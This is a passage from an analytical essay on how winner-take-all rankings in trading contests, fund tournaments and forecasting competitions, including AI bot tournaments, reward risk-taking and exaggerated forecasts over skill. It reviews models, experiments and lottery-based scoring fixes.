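A better field can also make a skilled winner less likely. With two contestants and the same success rates, raising the skilled share from 58% to 62% lowers the chance of a skilled winner from about 82% to about 76%. Unskilled contestants become less likely to meet each other, so playing safe is no longer their best strategy. Hvide and Kristiansen prove that a contest with an unlimited number of contestants can be worse at selecting skilled winners than a contest with two.

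They also describe a more extreme version, in which results follow a bell curve and contestants can increase its spread without limit or penalty. The weaker contestants then choose such a large spread that the winner is effectively random, however large the difference in skill. Fang and Noe (2021), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, similarly conclude that when many people compete for a few promotions, they take large risks, and performance becomes less closely related to ability.

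These effects require contestants to respond to the competition, so agents with fixed habits won't start gambling when another agent enters. But adding more agents that already gamble still makes it more likely that at least one of them finishes above a skilled agent.

### Risk in place of effort

Ranking can also reduce the reward for becoming more skilled. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models a contest in which players choose both how hard to work and how widely their results vary. Effort raises a player's average result, but players would rather avoid it. In the only equilibrium, players take too much risk and put in little effort.

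To see why, suppose two players put in the same effort and their results each have normally distributed luck with standard deviation σ. A small increase e in one player's result raises its chance of winning by about

e/(2√π × σ), or 0.28 × e/σ.

If both players multiply σ, the spread of their results, by ten, the same improvement has only a tenth of the effect on their chance of winning. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that evenly matched players both benefit from this because they can put in less effort. The incentive to take risks can reverse when both players wrongly believe they are the favourite, since a favourite may prefer less risk. In an AI contest, the effort might be a developer's work on better forecasts, while changing the stake size takes almost no work.

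*Gambling in Contests* (Ryvkin et al., 2022) finds that allowing gambling can raise both effort and earnings. In an ordinary winner-take-all contest, players randomise how hard they work to stay unpredictable, even though steady effort would be less of a burden when each extra hour of work is harder than the last. The paper also finds that a suitable limit on risk-taking can raise effort to the highest feasible level. Whether a contest discourages work on skill therefore depends on what kinds of gambling its rules allow.

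### Changing the prizes

An evaluator who wants to keep a rank score can reduce gambling by spreading the reward over more places. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) extend Seel and Strack's model to any set of prizes that never pays a lower place more than a higher one. They prove that, for a fixed total reward, more unequal prizes make players gamble for longer. Winner-take-all produces the most gambling, and paying everyone except the last-placed player the same amount, in effect a penalty for coming last, produces the least.

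Their method replaces the chance of winning with the expected prize, which must again rise in a straight line with final wealth. Applying it to ten equally skilled players who start with $1,000 and make fair bets gives these results:

| Who is paid | Highest possible balance | Median balance | Share finishing above $1,000 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | $10,000 | $20 | 23% | $2,065 |
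| First five places equally | $2,000 | $1,000 | 50% | $810 |
| Everyone except last place, equally | $1,111 | $1,109 | 77% | $229 |

The last-place penalty reduces the standard deviation by a factor of nine. Nutz and Zhang show that when bets lose money on average, more equal prizes also reduce the average loss, because players stop sooner.

Less gambling doesn't necessarily make the order of the players more informative. A contestant with a guaranteed profit of 10% finishes behind two players on average when its nine opponents gamble for first place. It finishes behind more than five when they only want to avoid last place, because most of them then make a profit of around 11% by risking an occasional large loss. The contestant almost never comes first, but it avoids last place 99% of the time. The result is therefore useful if the evaluator reports only who came last, but misleading if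 readers treat the rest of the table as an order of skill.

Nutz and Zhang show that winner-take-all gives the highest expected result for the top-ranked player, even when the bets are unfavourable. That suits an architecture competition, where the organiser will build the winning design and can ignore the others. But an evaluator of trading agents wants to know which agent to trust in future, and the winner's simulated balance has no value in itself.

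Nutz and Zhang assume equal players, so their results don't show how to identify the best agent when skill differs. *Lowering the Bar and Limiting the Field* (2020) addresses selection directly, using the example of applicants competing for a fixed number of university places. If there are enough applicants per place, the university can approve more people than it can admit and then draw lots among them. This reduces risk-taking without lowering the average quality of those admitted. An AI evaluator could do something similar by publishing an unordered list of the agents that passed.

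Hvide finds that giving the highest prize to the player with the most moderate result can restore high effort and low risk. But Hvide and Kristiansen point out that this rule gives contestants a reason to throw away some of their output, as a fund manager could do by inflating trading costs. A trading agent might likewise lose money on purpose to get closer to the middle.

Penalties can also increase gambling. *Gambling in Contests with Regret* (Feng and Hobson, 2018) analyses a contest that penalises a losing player for stopping too soon, when its wealth would later have risen high enough to win. With two players and a penalty as large as the prize, each gambles as if it faced two opponents. A developer who is blamed for missing a winning trade may have a similar reason to take more risk.

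### Averages over a few runs

These results also apply to a leaderboard of average profits if its readers care only about the order, because each agent's average is then treated like a single final balance in the contests above.

Averaging over five runs makes it harder to overtake a guaranteed profit with fair bets, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each run starts with $1,000 and the skilled rival always makes exactly 10%. A gambler with no skill then needs a total of slightly more than $5,500 across its five runs to finish ahead. It can try to reach that total in a single run, with about an 18% chance of success (1/5.5). It needs only one success, and the chance of at least one in five independent runs is about 63%. The rival stays in first place about 13% of the time against two gamblers using this plan, and about once in 8,000 evaluations against nine.

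If the gambler can remember its earlier runs, averaging offers no protection at all. In the first run, it tries to turn $1,000 into slightly more than $1,500. If it succeeds, it stops betting and keeps the $1,000 it receives in each of the other four runs, which brings the average to just over $1,100. If it fails, it aims for just over $2,500 in the second run, then $3,500, $4,500 and $5,500, and stops as soon as one attempt succeeds. The chance that all five attempts fail is

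1/3 × 3/5 × 5/7 × 7/9 × 9/11 = 1/11.

The gambler overtakes the rival about 91% of the time, as it would in a single run. An evaluator can prevent this by starting each run without any record of the others, but a developer who sees the results between runs could still adjust the agent's stakes.

Selection produces similar results even if no agent plans for them. If nine lottery agents enter an evaluation with five runs each, they place 45 bets, each with a 5% chance of winning, and there is about a 90% chance that at least one wins. A single $20,000 win gives that agent an average of at least $4,000 over its five runs, well above the steady agent's expected $2,705.

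## How a contestant's standing changes its risk-taking

In Seel and Strack's model, players gamble without seeing each other's wealth. When contestants can see the standings, the best amount of risk for each one depends on whether it is ahead and how much time is left.

Suppose two traders compete for a single prize. The leader has $1,200 in cash and the follower has $1,000. The only bet available pays even money and wins 45% of the time, so it loses an average of ten cents per dollar staked. Under a mean-profit score, the follower shouldn't bet. But if only first place counts, holding cash guarantees that the follower loses the contest.

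With one bet left, the follower can stake $201 and finish first 45% of the time. With two bets left, it stakes $201, and if that loses, it stakes $402 of the remaining $799. Its chance of finishing first is then

0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.6975,

or about 70%. The plan lowers its expected final balance by about $42, which doesn't matter to a contestant who gets nothing for second place.

Even a trader with good bets has to take more risk as the deadline approaches if it is behind. If the steady agent is the follower and has 100 of its usual bets left, it can keep staking 10% and still pass $1,200 about 62% of the time. With two bets left, it has to win both at that stake to pass $1,200, which happens 30% of the time. Staking $201, and then $402 if the first bet loses, raises the chance to about 80%.

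The leader's best defence is to copy the follower's bet. If the follower stakes $201 on a rise in bitcoin and the leader sees this and does the same, the gap stays at $200 whether the price rises or falls. The bet may be bad for both, but the leader still finishes first. The follower therefore needs a bet that the leader can't see or copy. *Rank matters* (Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler, 2014) describes an experiment by Nieken and Sliwka in which two contestants chose between a safe and a risky strategy. Leaders were more likely to play safe when the outcomes were independent, but sometimes copied the follower's risky choice when the outcomes were correlated.

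### A wealth goal with a deadline

*Reaching Goals by a Deadline* (Browne, 1997) shows how an investor who can trade continuously can maximise the chance of reaching a given level of wealth by a given date. With one stock, the best policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the stock finishes above a certain price and nothing otherwise.

Take an investor with $1,000 and a goal of $1,200, and assume that cash earns no interest. The investor buys options that pay $1,200 in total, choosing the price level so that they cost exactly $1,000. If the stock has no expected return, the options pay off with probability 1,000/1,200, or 83%, which is the limit for fair bets. If the stock has a positive expected return, standard option pricing gives

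chance of success = Φ(Φ⁻¹(w/b) + S√T),

where w is current wealth, b is the goal, T is the time left in years, S is the stock's annual Sharpe ratio, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the chance is about 93% with a year left but only 87% with a month left. A good investment barely improves on a fair gamble when the deadline is near.

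An investor can get the same payoff by trading the stock itself. The position, as a multiple of current wealth, is

φ(Φ⁻¹(w/b)) / ((w/b) × σ√T),

where φ is the normal density and σ is the stock's annual volatility. The table uses a volatility of 20% and a goal of $1,200.

| Time left | Position with $600 | Position with $1,000 | Position with $1,140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.0 times wealth | 1.5 times | 0.5 times |
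| One month | 14 times | 5.2 times | 1.9 times |
| One week | 29 times | 11 times | 3.9 times |
| One trading day | 63 times | 24 times | 8.6 times |

If the stock's Sharpe ratio is 0.5, the Kelly stake is 2.5 times wealth, regardless of the date or the balance. An investor far behind the goal takes much more risk than that, and one who is close to it with plenty of time left takes much less. The formula for the goal-seeking investor's position doesn't include the stock's expected return, as long as that return is positive. Heavy borrowing in the last week therefore doesn't show that a trader has found a good bet.

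Browne shows that, with several assets, an index built from the log-optimal portfolio replaces the single stock. This resembles Bell and Cover's result, in which the investor also combines log-optimal investing with a gamble. Real contests differ because the balance to beat can move and most brokers won't lend 24 times a client's wealth. With a lower leverage limit, a trader far behind on the last day may have no chance of catching up.

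### Contests that can end at any time

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies a contest that ends at a random time, when whoever is ahead takes the whole prize. The title refers to the long, desperate throw that a losing American football team tries when time is short. The two contestants can see each other's progress, and each decides at every moment whether to quit or to pay a running cost and continue. Those who continue choose between a safe method with steady progress and a risky one with uncertain progress.

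The follower always uses the risky method, however bad its average result, until it falls so far behind that it quits. If the follower played safe, the leader could do the same and keep the gap constant, so the follower would be spending resources on a contest it would lose.

The leader's choice depends on how good the risky method is:

- If its average progress is no better than the safe method's, only the follower uses it.
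- If its average progress is much better, both contestants use it throughout.
- If its average progress is only somewhat better, the leader plays safe while the gap is small but takes the risk when the follower is close to quitting. By then the leader can afford a bad result, and a good one would drive the follower out.

Standing can also make a leader too cautious. In the third case, a contestant with a small lead turns down a method that would improve its average result.

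The larger the prize is relative to the cost of staying in the contest, the further behind the follower can fall before it quits. The following figures assume that the risky method makes the same average progress as the safe one and that future prizes are not discounted. If the prize is worth twice the average cost of staying to the end, Liu's equations imply that the follower quits when the gap reaches about 0.6 times the risky method's typical swing over the contest's average length. If the prize is worth ten times the cost, it quits at about 1.6 times that swing. In the limit of zero cost, it never quits. An AI agent in a trading contest usually pays nothing to continue, so it is close to this case and has a reason to gamble however far behind it is.

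Liu also asks how to divide a fixed prize budget when the follower has some chance of succeeding before the leader. Winner-take-all is best when the budget is too small to keep both contestants from ever quitting. With a larger budget, the organiser should split the money almost equally, with slightly more for the winner, because both contestants then find it worth continuing however large the gap between them.

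"Best" here means getting a success as soon as possible, which is equivalent to keeping the follower in the contest for as long as possible. That goal suits a research race. But Liu, like Nutz and Zhang, assumes the contestants are equally skilled, so the result doesn't show which prizes would identify the better agent.

### Fund managers in the second half of the year

Mutual fund managers compete in something close to an annual contest, because investors move their money towards last year's best performers. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) traces the argument to Chevalier and Ellison (1997) and Sirri and Tufano (1998), who found that new investment is a convex function of performance rank, so a fund gains more from rising to the top than it loses from falling to the bottom. If a top fund attracted $100 million, a middling fund $10 million and a bottom fund nothing, a manager in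 the middle would attract $50 million on average by taking an even gamble between top and bottom, compared with $10 million by staying in the middle. Chevalier and Ellison also found that managers changed their risk late in the year in line with these incentives.

Bonuses can have the same effect. In strategy+business's *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical scheme that pays a bonus of 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter of comparable funds, 50% for the next quarter and nothing below the median. A manager heading for a finish just below the median loses no bonus by finishing last. The manager could still be fired for very large losses, which puts some limit on the incentive to gamble.

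*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) tested whether standing affects risk-taking in 334 growth-oriented funds. By Brown and Starks's account, the study treated each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate contest and split the funds at mid-year into winners, with returns above the median, and losers, with returns below it. For each fund, it then divided the standard deviation of returns after mid-year by the standard deviation before mid-year. If standing had no effect on risk, losers and winners would have been equally likely to show a large increase. The losers raised their risk more than the winners did, and the difference was greatest in the last few years of the sample.

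The test relies on measuring changes in risk accurately, which is hard with monthly data because half a year contains only about six returns. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the analysis with daily returns, and the effect disappeared. Busse attributes the difference to bias in the monthly estimates caused by correlation between a fund's returns on consecutive days.

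If the correlation between one day's return and the next is just 0.1, the standard deviation of monthly returns is about 10% higher than if the days were independent, even with the same daily standard deviation. A rise in this correlation from the first half of the year to the second can therefore look like a decision to take more risk. The incentive to take more risk remains, but Busse's objection makes the 1996 finding weak evidence that managers acted on it.

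### Paying for rank and showing it

Experiments can measure risk directly, and they can separate being paid by rank from knowing one's rank, which fund managers experience together. In an early experiment that Dijk and colleagues summarise, James and Isaac (2000) found that tournament pay led to larger price bubbles in a laboratory asset market.

Dijk and colleagues put people in groups of ten and gave each person 15,000 tokens. In each of 12 periods, they had to buy exactly 100 shares, divided as they liked among several lotteries with an expected profit of zero:

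| Lottery | Result per share |
|---|---|
| Rare large gain | Lose 15 tokens with probability 5/6, gain 75 with probability 1/6 |
| Balanced | Gain or lose 20 tokens with equal probability |
| Rare large loss | Gain 15 tokens with probability 5/6, lose 75 with probability 1/6 |

The first and third lotteries have the same variance but differently shaped distributions of gains and losses. A contestant who needs 5,000 more tokens in the last period can get them only by buying the lottery with the rare large gain, because 100 shares of the balanced lottery gain at most 2,000. A leader, who only needs to stay ahead, has reason to prefer frequent small gains.

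Each lottery had two versions. In one, a single die decided everybody's result, and in the other, each person had a separate die. Dijk and colleagues predicted that leaders would prefer the shared die, because a result that affects everybody equally doesn't change the order, and that those behind would prefer separate dice.

One set of groups earned money in proportion to their tokens and saw only their own results. A second set had the same pay but also saw how they were doing relative to the others. A third set was paid entirely by relative performance. Rank had no effect on people in the first set, who couldn't see it. In the second and third sets, people who were behind preferred the rare large gain and people who were ahead preferred the rare large loss, and the pattern was almost identical in the two sets.

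In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran a similar comparison with 252 finance professionals and 432 students. The figures below come from the 2016 working paper, which covered 204 of the professionals. Participants started with €90, and the students' stakes were a third as large. Over eight periods, they divided their money between a safe asset returning 1.5% and a risky one with an expected return of 3.6% and a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could borrow to invest up to 200% of their wealth in the risky asset.

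Everyone was in a group of six. The baseline condition paid people according to their final wealth, and the ranking condition kept that pay but showed an anonymous league table after every period. In the tournament condition, the top three shared all the money and the bottom three got nothing. The average share of wealth in the risky asset was:

| Condition | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
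| Baseline | 87.8% | 74.0% |
| Ranking shown, no effect on pay | 104.1% | 76.9% |
| Tournament pay | 110.8% | 104.5% |

For professionals, showing the league table accounted for most of the increase in risk-taking, and adding tournament pay made no statistically significant further difference. Students took significantly more risk only when rank affected their pay. Those who were behind reacted most. After adjusting for returns, professionals in first place put about 95% of their wealth in the risky asset whether or not they saw the table. Professionals in the bottom three places put in 116% to 120% when they saw it, around 30 percentage points more than those who were equally far behind but didn't see it.

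The overbetting was small. With these returns, the stake that maximises log growth is roughly 83% of wealth, so the baseline group was close to it. Raising the stake to 118% lowers log growth by only about 0.0015 per period. The risky asset also had the higher expected return, so taking more risk raised average profit. The experiment shows that rank affects how much people stake, but not that they would accept a bet with an expected loss to improve their rank.

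People who are behind have usually also just lost money, and losses may affect risk-taking separately from rank. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, separated the two by assigning places at random. They gave each member of a group of six a starting balance between $31.50 and $54, in equal steps of $4.50. Each member then chose between a certain $2.25 and a lottery with a 75% chance of gaining $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The lottery's average profit was also $2.25, but a win was enough to close a gap of two places in the starting ranking.

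The 805 professionals took more risk when they were behind, even though rank didn't affect pay. They did so to about the same extent when investing real clients' own money, with the clients bearing any losses. Tentative evidence suggested that the effect was weaker for professionals whose pay didn't depend on the result. In experiments, people with less money usually take less risk, so the low balances themselves are less likely to have caused the gambling.

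### Several entries and the accounts that survive

A contestant with several accounts can gamble without relying on luck. Suppose a trading contest ranks accounts by percentage return, and one person enters eight accounts with $1,000 each. The trader stakes everything in four accounts on a rise in some price and everything in the other four on a fall. Ignoring costs, four accounts double. The trader repeats the split with those four, then with the two that remain. One account always ends with $8,000, a return of 700%, but the other seven are empty, so the trader has made no profit overall.

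With fair bets, one account's chance of multiplying its balance by a is at most 1/a, so the chance that at least one of m accounts does so is at most m/a. Opposing bets reach this limit because no two accounts succeed together. If eight accounts make opposing bets, one is certain to multiply its balance by eight, compared with a chance of about 66% that at least one does so if the bets are independent. An organiser can remove the advantage by adding up all of a person's accounts before calculating the return, which is zero for the eight opposing accounts. A developer who enters several versions of an agent in a leaderboard has the same advantage, even if the versions bet in different directions by chance.

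Records of past winners create a similar illusion even when everybody has one account. If 1,000 traders without an edge each start with $1,000 and make three independent all-or-nothing bets at even money, about 125 survive with $8,000 each. A history that lists only surviving accounts shows an average return of 700%, while the average over all 1,000 traders is zero. This survivorship bias makes reckless strategies look especially good because the accounts they wipe out are missing from the record.

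An account that wins a contest can do much worse afterward if the trader continues in the same way. The leveraged agent, which stakes half its bankroll on each bet, wins nine of its first ten bets about 2% of the time, turning $1,000 into about $19,200. Its log growth is still −0.089 per bet, so a typical account in this position is back at $1,000 after about 33 more bets. The results of a contest that stops after ten bets don't include this fall. Kirchler and colleagues cite research finding little persistence in real funds' performance from one period to the next, although investors still put their money into recent winners.

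Liu's model, the bubble experiment by James and Isaac, the incentives of fund managers and the advantage of multiple entries all involve prizes, including the publicity or new business that comes with a high place. Dijk and colleagues and Kirchler and colleagues tested unpaid rankings and found that seeing a rank can also change risk-taking, at least among some people. An evaluator who removes the prize but still shows contestants a live ranking may therefore remove only part of the incentive.

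## Forecasting contests in which an honest probability loses

An evaluator can take bet sizes out of the score by asking agents for probabilities, as Prophet Arena does when it ranks models by Brier score alongside their betting returns. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reports score best on average. But if only the top score wins, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating, for the same reason that gambling helps in a contest for the largest balance.

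### Two proper scores

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. Its Brier score for that event is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, and lower is better. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = p.

The logarithmic score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, and higher is better. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is

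p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q).

This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best report is again q = p.

A bettor who splits a bankroll between the two sides of an even-money bet, in proportions q and 1 − q, ends up with either 2q or 2(1 − q) times the original amount. The bettor's log growth is therefore the expected log score of forecasting q, plus ln 2. A forecaster who reports 100% for an event that doesn't happen gets a log score of minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score is 1.

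### Exaggerating a few forecasts

Suppose ten forecasters predict 20 independent events, and all ten correctly believe that each event has an 80% chance. If they all report 80%, they tie with an expected Brier score of 0.16, and a random tiebreak gives each a 10% chance of first place.

Suppose one of them reports 100% on three events. On each, it beats its rivals by 0.04 if the event happens and loses to them by 0.36 if it doesn't. It comes first if all three happen, which has a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. Its expected average score worsens only from 0.160 to 0.166.

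The best number of forecasts to exaggerate depends on the rivals. The last column below assumes that each of the nine rivals reports 100% on one event and that no two forecasters exaggerate their forecasts for the same event.

| Events reported at 100% | Expected Brier score | Chance of first place, honest rivals | Chance of first place, exaggerating rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | 10% | about 1 in 2 million |
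| One | 0.162 | 80% | 10% |
| Two | 0.164 | 64% | 64% |
| Three | 0.166 | 51% | 51% |

A forecaster can get ahead of honest rivals by exaggerating one forecast. Once the rivals each exaggerate one too, the forecaster needs to exaggerate two to get ahead, and an honest forecaster wins only if none of the nine events whose chances the rivals exaggerated happens.

Switching to the log score doesn't help. Reporting 100% on an uncertain event gives an expected log score of minus infinity, but the chance of finishing first stays essentially the same. A contestant who cares only about winning doesn't mind how far behind they finish when they lose.

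### Forecasters who want to beat each other

Forecasters with different beliefs also have a reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it instead reports above 90%, it wins if the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance.

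Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model a milder kind of competition, in which two forecasters predict one event and each cares about a mixture of its own proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Each forecaster bases its belief on a noisy observation of the truth and anticipates the other's behaviour. Lichtendahl and Winkler find that a competitive forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the one it believes.

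Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that someone who takes these exaggerated reports at face value may think that well-calibrated forecasters are overconfident. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the events it gives an 80% chance happen.) In an AI evaluation, an analyst could therefore mistake a model's response to the ranking for a defect in its judgement.

Exaggerated forecasts aren't always worse for the person using them. Witkowski and colleagues cite later work by Lichtendahl and others in which, under certain assumptions about what forecasters know, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages in practice and can use honest reports.

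### Why the winner is often not the best forecaster

Even if every forecaster is honest, the most accurate one may have little chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her forecast is correct.

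Adding more events to a contest helps an honest forecaster, but not always enough. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulates contests with 300 forecasters and 100 events whose true probabilities range from 5% to 95%. Each forecaster has a fixed error size, and these sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. On every event, a forecaster with an error of 10 points reports a probability that is either 10 points too high or 10 too low, at random.

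When two forecasters are compared in this model, one whose error is 5 points smaller than the other's gets the better score about 75% of the time, and one whose error is 10 points smaller does so about 90% of the time. In the full contest, however, the winner is most likely to be around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the most accurate ones never win.

Aldous explains this with a simpler case, in which all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always gets a total Brier score of 25. A forecaster who randomly reports 40% or 60% for each event has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With 20 such forecasters, at least one beats the perfect forecaster in about 95% of contests. The best forecasters all make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same score, while the weaker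 ones' scores vary more, so a few of them beat the best by luck.

The paradox depends on some forecasters being very close to the truth. When Aldous sets the errors to range from 15 to 45 points, more accurate forecasters are more likely to win, though the winners still aren't strongly concentrated among the best. The model also assumes that errors are independent across forecasters and events. Aldous regards this as a serious limitation, because people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. AI agents built on the same few language models probably share many errors too, so fewer of them would have independent chances to get lucky.

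### Incentives on forecasting platforms

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) combine both effects by simulating contests in which some forecasters deliberately exaggerate. One simulation has 35 forecasters and ten yes-or-no questions. Five skilled forecasters each take the question they consider closest to 50% and change their answer to either 0% or 100% at random. These five are the most likely to finish in the top five, followed by unskilled forecasters and then by skilled forecasters who make all their answers slightly more extreme. Skilled forecasters who answer honestly are the least likely.

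The gain can be smaller when the questions ask for a quantity instead of a yes or no. Sempere and Lawsen simulate a perfect forecaster who answers five such questions against 30 rivals. The forecaster reaches the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 17.3% with the best distortion they found, which changes two answers. After roughly ten questions, distorting a single answer gains much less.

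A platform can also reward exaggeration without any ranking if its score isn't proper. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged the Brier score over the time a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and if it doesn't, the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, but otherwise they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected score is

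0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²,

which is lowest at q = 74%, even though the true probability is 10%. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem, and that its in-house platform for its best forecasters used a proper score.

At least one contest winner has described optimising for rank on purpose. In March Machine Learning Mania, an annual contest run by the data science site Kaggle, contestants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams in the American college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", according to the interview, which Witkowski and colleagues quote. One win doesn't show that this works better than honest forecasting.

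Kaggle allowed two entries per contestant. A contestant could therefore give a team a 100% chance of winning in one entry and 0% in the other, and one entry would be certain to gain from that game. A trader gets the same advantage by opening several accounts and making opposing bets.

### Metaculus bot tournaments

Metaculus, another forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments for AI forecasting bots. Its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* had a $58,000 prize pool. Each user could enter only one bot that was eligible for prizes, so users had less to gain from entering bots with opposing forecasts. Bots had to forecast without human help and explain each forecast. For the summer tournament, Metaculus (2026) announced a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions.

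Metaculus scores the bots with spot peer scores. A peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of the other forecasters on the same question. "Spot" means that only the forecast standing at one set time counts. A bot can't change the other forecasters' log scores, so it still maximizes its expected peer score by reporting its honest probability.

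The prizes change this incentive slightly. Metaculus's leaderboard for the fourth quarter of 2024 lists payments proportional to the square of each prize-winner's total score. First place scored 4,020 and won $9,658, while second place scored 2,737 and won $4,477, so a score 47% higher earned more than twice as much.

Squaring scores rewards variance. If rivals' scores stay the same, a bot with an equal chance of scoring 1,500 or 3,500 has an expected prize about 16% larger than a bot that always scores 2,500, though their average scores are equal. This is a much weaker reason to gamble than a single prize, because the bot still earns something when it does badly. Many bots also seem to win prizes. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covers the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of the 39 developers who responded had won one.

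Even with hundreds of questions, the ranking of the top bots is uncertain. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, which cover 173 bots in 2026, none of the top ten scored well enough to be clearly distinguishable from the others. The best of Metaculus's simple baseline bots came 18th.

A bot's rank also depends heavily on who else takes part. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among 1,130 people in that spring's Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. It also placed 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

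### Choosing the winner by lottery

An organiser who wants to give one prize without encouraging exaggeration can use a lottery. Sempere and Lawsen suggest giving each forecaster a number of tickets based on their score, so that a better expected score means a better chance of winning. They warn that this may not be enough if forecasters care more about the reputation of coming first than about the prize.

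Witkowski and colleagues prove that some randomness is necessary. Without it, a forecaster can always find two different sets of forecasts that win under exactly the same outcomes, so an honest report can't always be strictly better than every alternative. Their own method works as follows:

1. Every forecaster reports a probability for every event.
2. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser gives each forecast a score R = 1 − (Brier score), so that 1 is perfect and 0 is worst.
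3. For each event, the organiser holds a lottery for one point. With n forecasters, each forecaster's chance of winning the point is 1/n × (1 + its own R − the average R of the others).
4. The forecaster with the most points wins the prize, and a random draw settles ties.

The chances in step 3 are never negative and always add up to one. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the others.

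In the example of Alice, Bob and Charlie, their scores are 0.75, 0.99 and 0.19 if the event happens, so Alice's chance of the point is 1/3 × (1 + 0.75 − 0.59), or about 39%. Bob's is 51% and Charlie's is 11%. If the event doesn't happen, Bob and Charlie swap chances and Alice keeps her 39%. Alice therefore has the best chance before the outcome is known. If she reports 100% instead of 50%, her chance falls to about 30%.

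Exaggeration doesn't help because each event is worth either one point or none. A forecaster can change only its chance of getting the point, and an honest forecast makes that chance highest on average. It can't trade a lower average for a small chance of many points from one event.

Witkowski and colleagues require that learning about one event doesn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, and that the organiser draws the lotteries only after all forecasts are in. The method also needs a score with a worst possible value, which rules out the log score.

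### The price of honesty

The lotteries add a lot of luck. Suppose 100 forecasters answer 400 questions, and the best has an average score 0.05 better than everyone else's. This is a large lead, equivalent to having typical errors of 10 percentage points when everyone else's are 24. If everybody reported honestly and made independent errors, ranking by average score would almost always put the best forecaster first. With lotteries, the best forecaster gets 4.2 points on average and each rival gets about 4. The luckiest of the 99 rivals usually gets at least nine, so the best forecaster wins only slightly more than 1% of the time.

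Witkowski and colleagues prove that the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of independent events grows. Their formula requires a number of events that grows roughly with the square of the number of forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues show that the same method needs only about n log n events, and that this can't be improved much further. They also propose a different method that needs only about log n. It picks the winner in a single draw, with chances proportional to

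e^(η × total score),

where η is a small number that the organiser chooses. A larger η favours the top scorer more strongly but leaves more room for exaggeration. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for η below 0.25, a forecaster never benefits from moving a report more than 4η away from its belief.

The table shows how many events, by their formulas, guarantee a 95% chance that a contest picks a near-best forecaster. A forecaster is near-best if their average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. Fewer events may be enough in practice.

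| Forecasters | Event lotteries, original proof | Event lotteries, improved proof | Single draw | Highest score, if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 17.6 million | 444,000 | 166,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 billion | 5.6 million | 212,000 | 2,000 |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that, apart from constant factors, strategic behaviour does no harm. But the constant factor here is about 100, and for ten forecasters the event lotteries have the better guarantee. A tolerance of 0.1 is also very loose. Even the worst of the 300 forecasters in Aldous's first simulation would count as near-best. Halving the tolerance requires about four times as many events.

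The settings behind the table use η = 0.0025, which keeps reports within one percentage point of the truth. In the contest with 400 questions, the best forecaster's total score is 20 points higher than its rivals', so it is only e^0.05, or about 1.05, times as likely to win as any one of them. Either method can therefore remove the reward for exaggeration in a contest the size of those Metaculus runs, but neither can reliably identify the best forecaster. An organiser who needs both would do better to pay each forecaster according to its score than to award a single prize.

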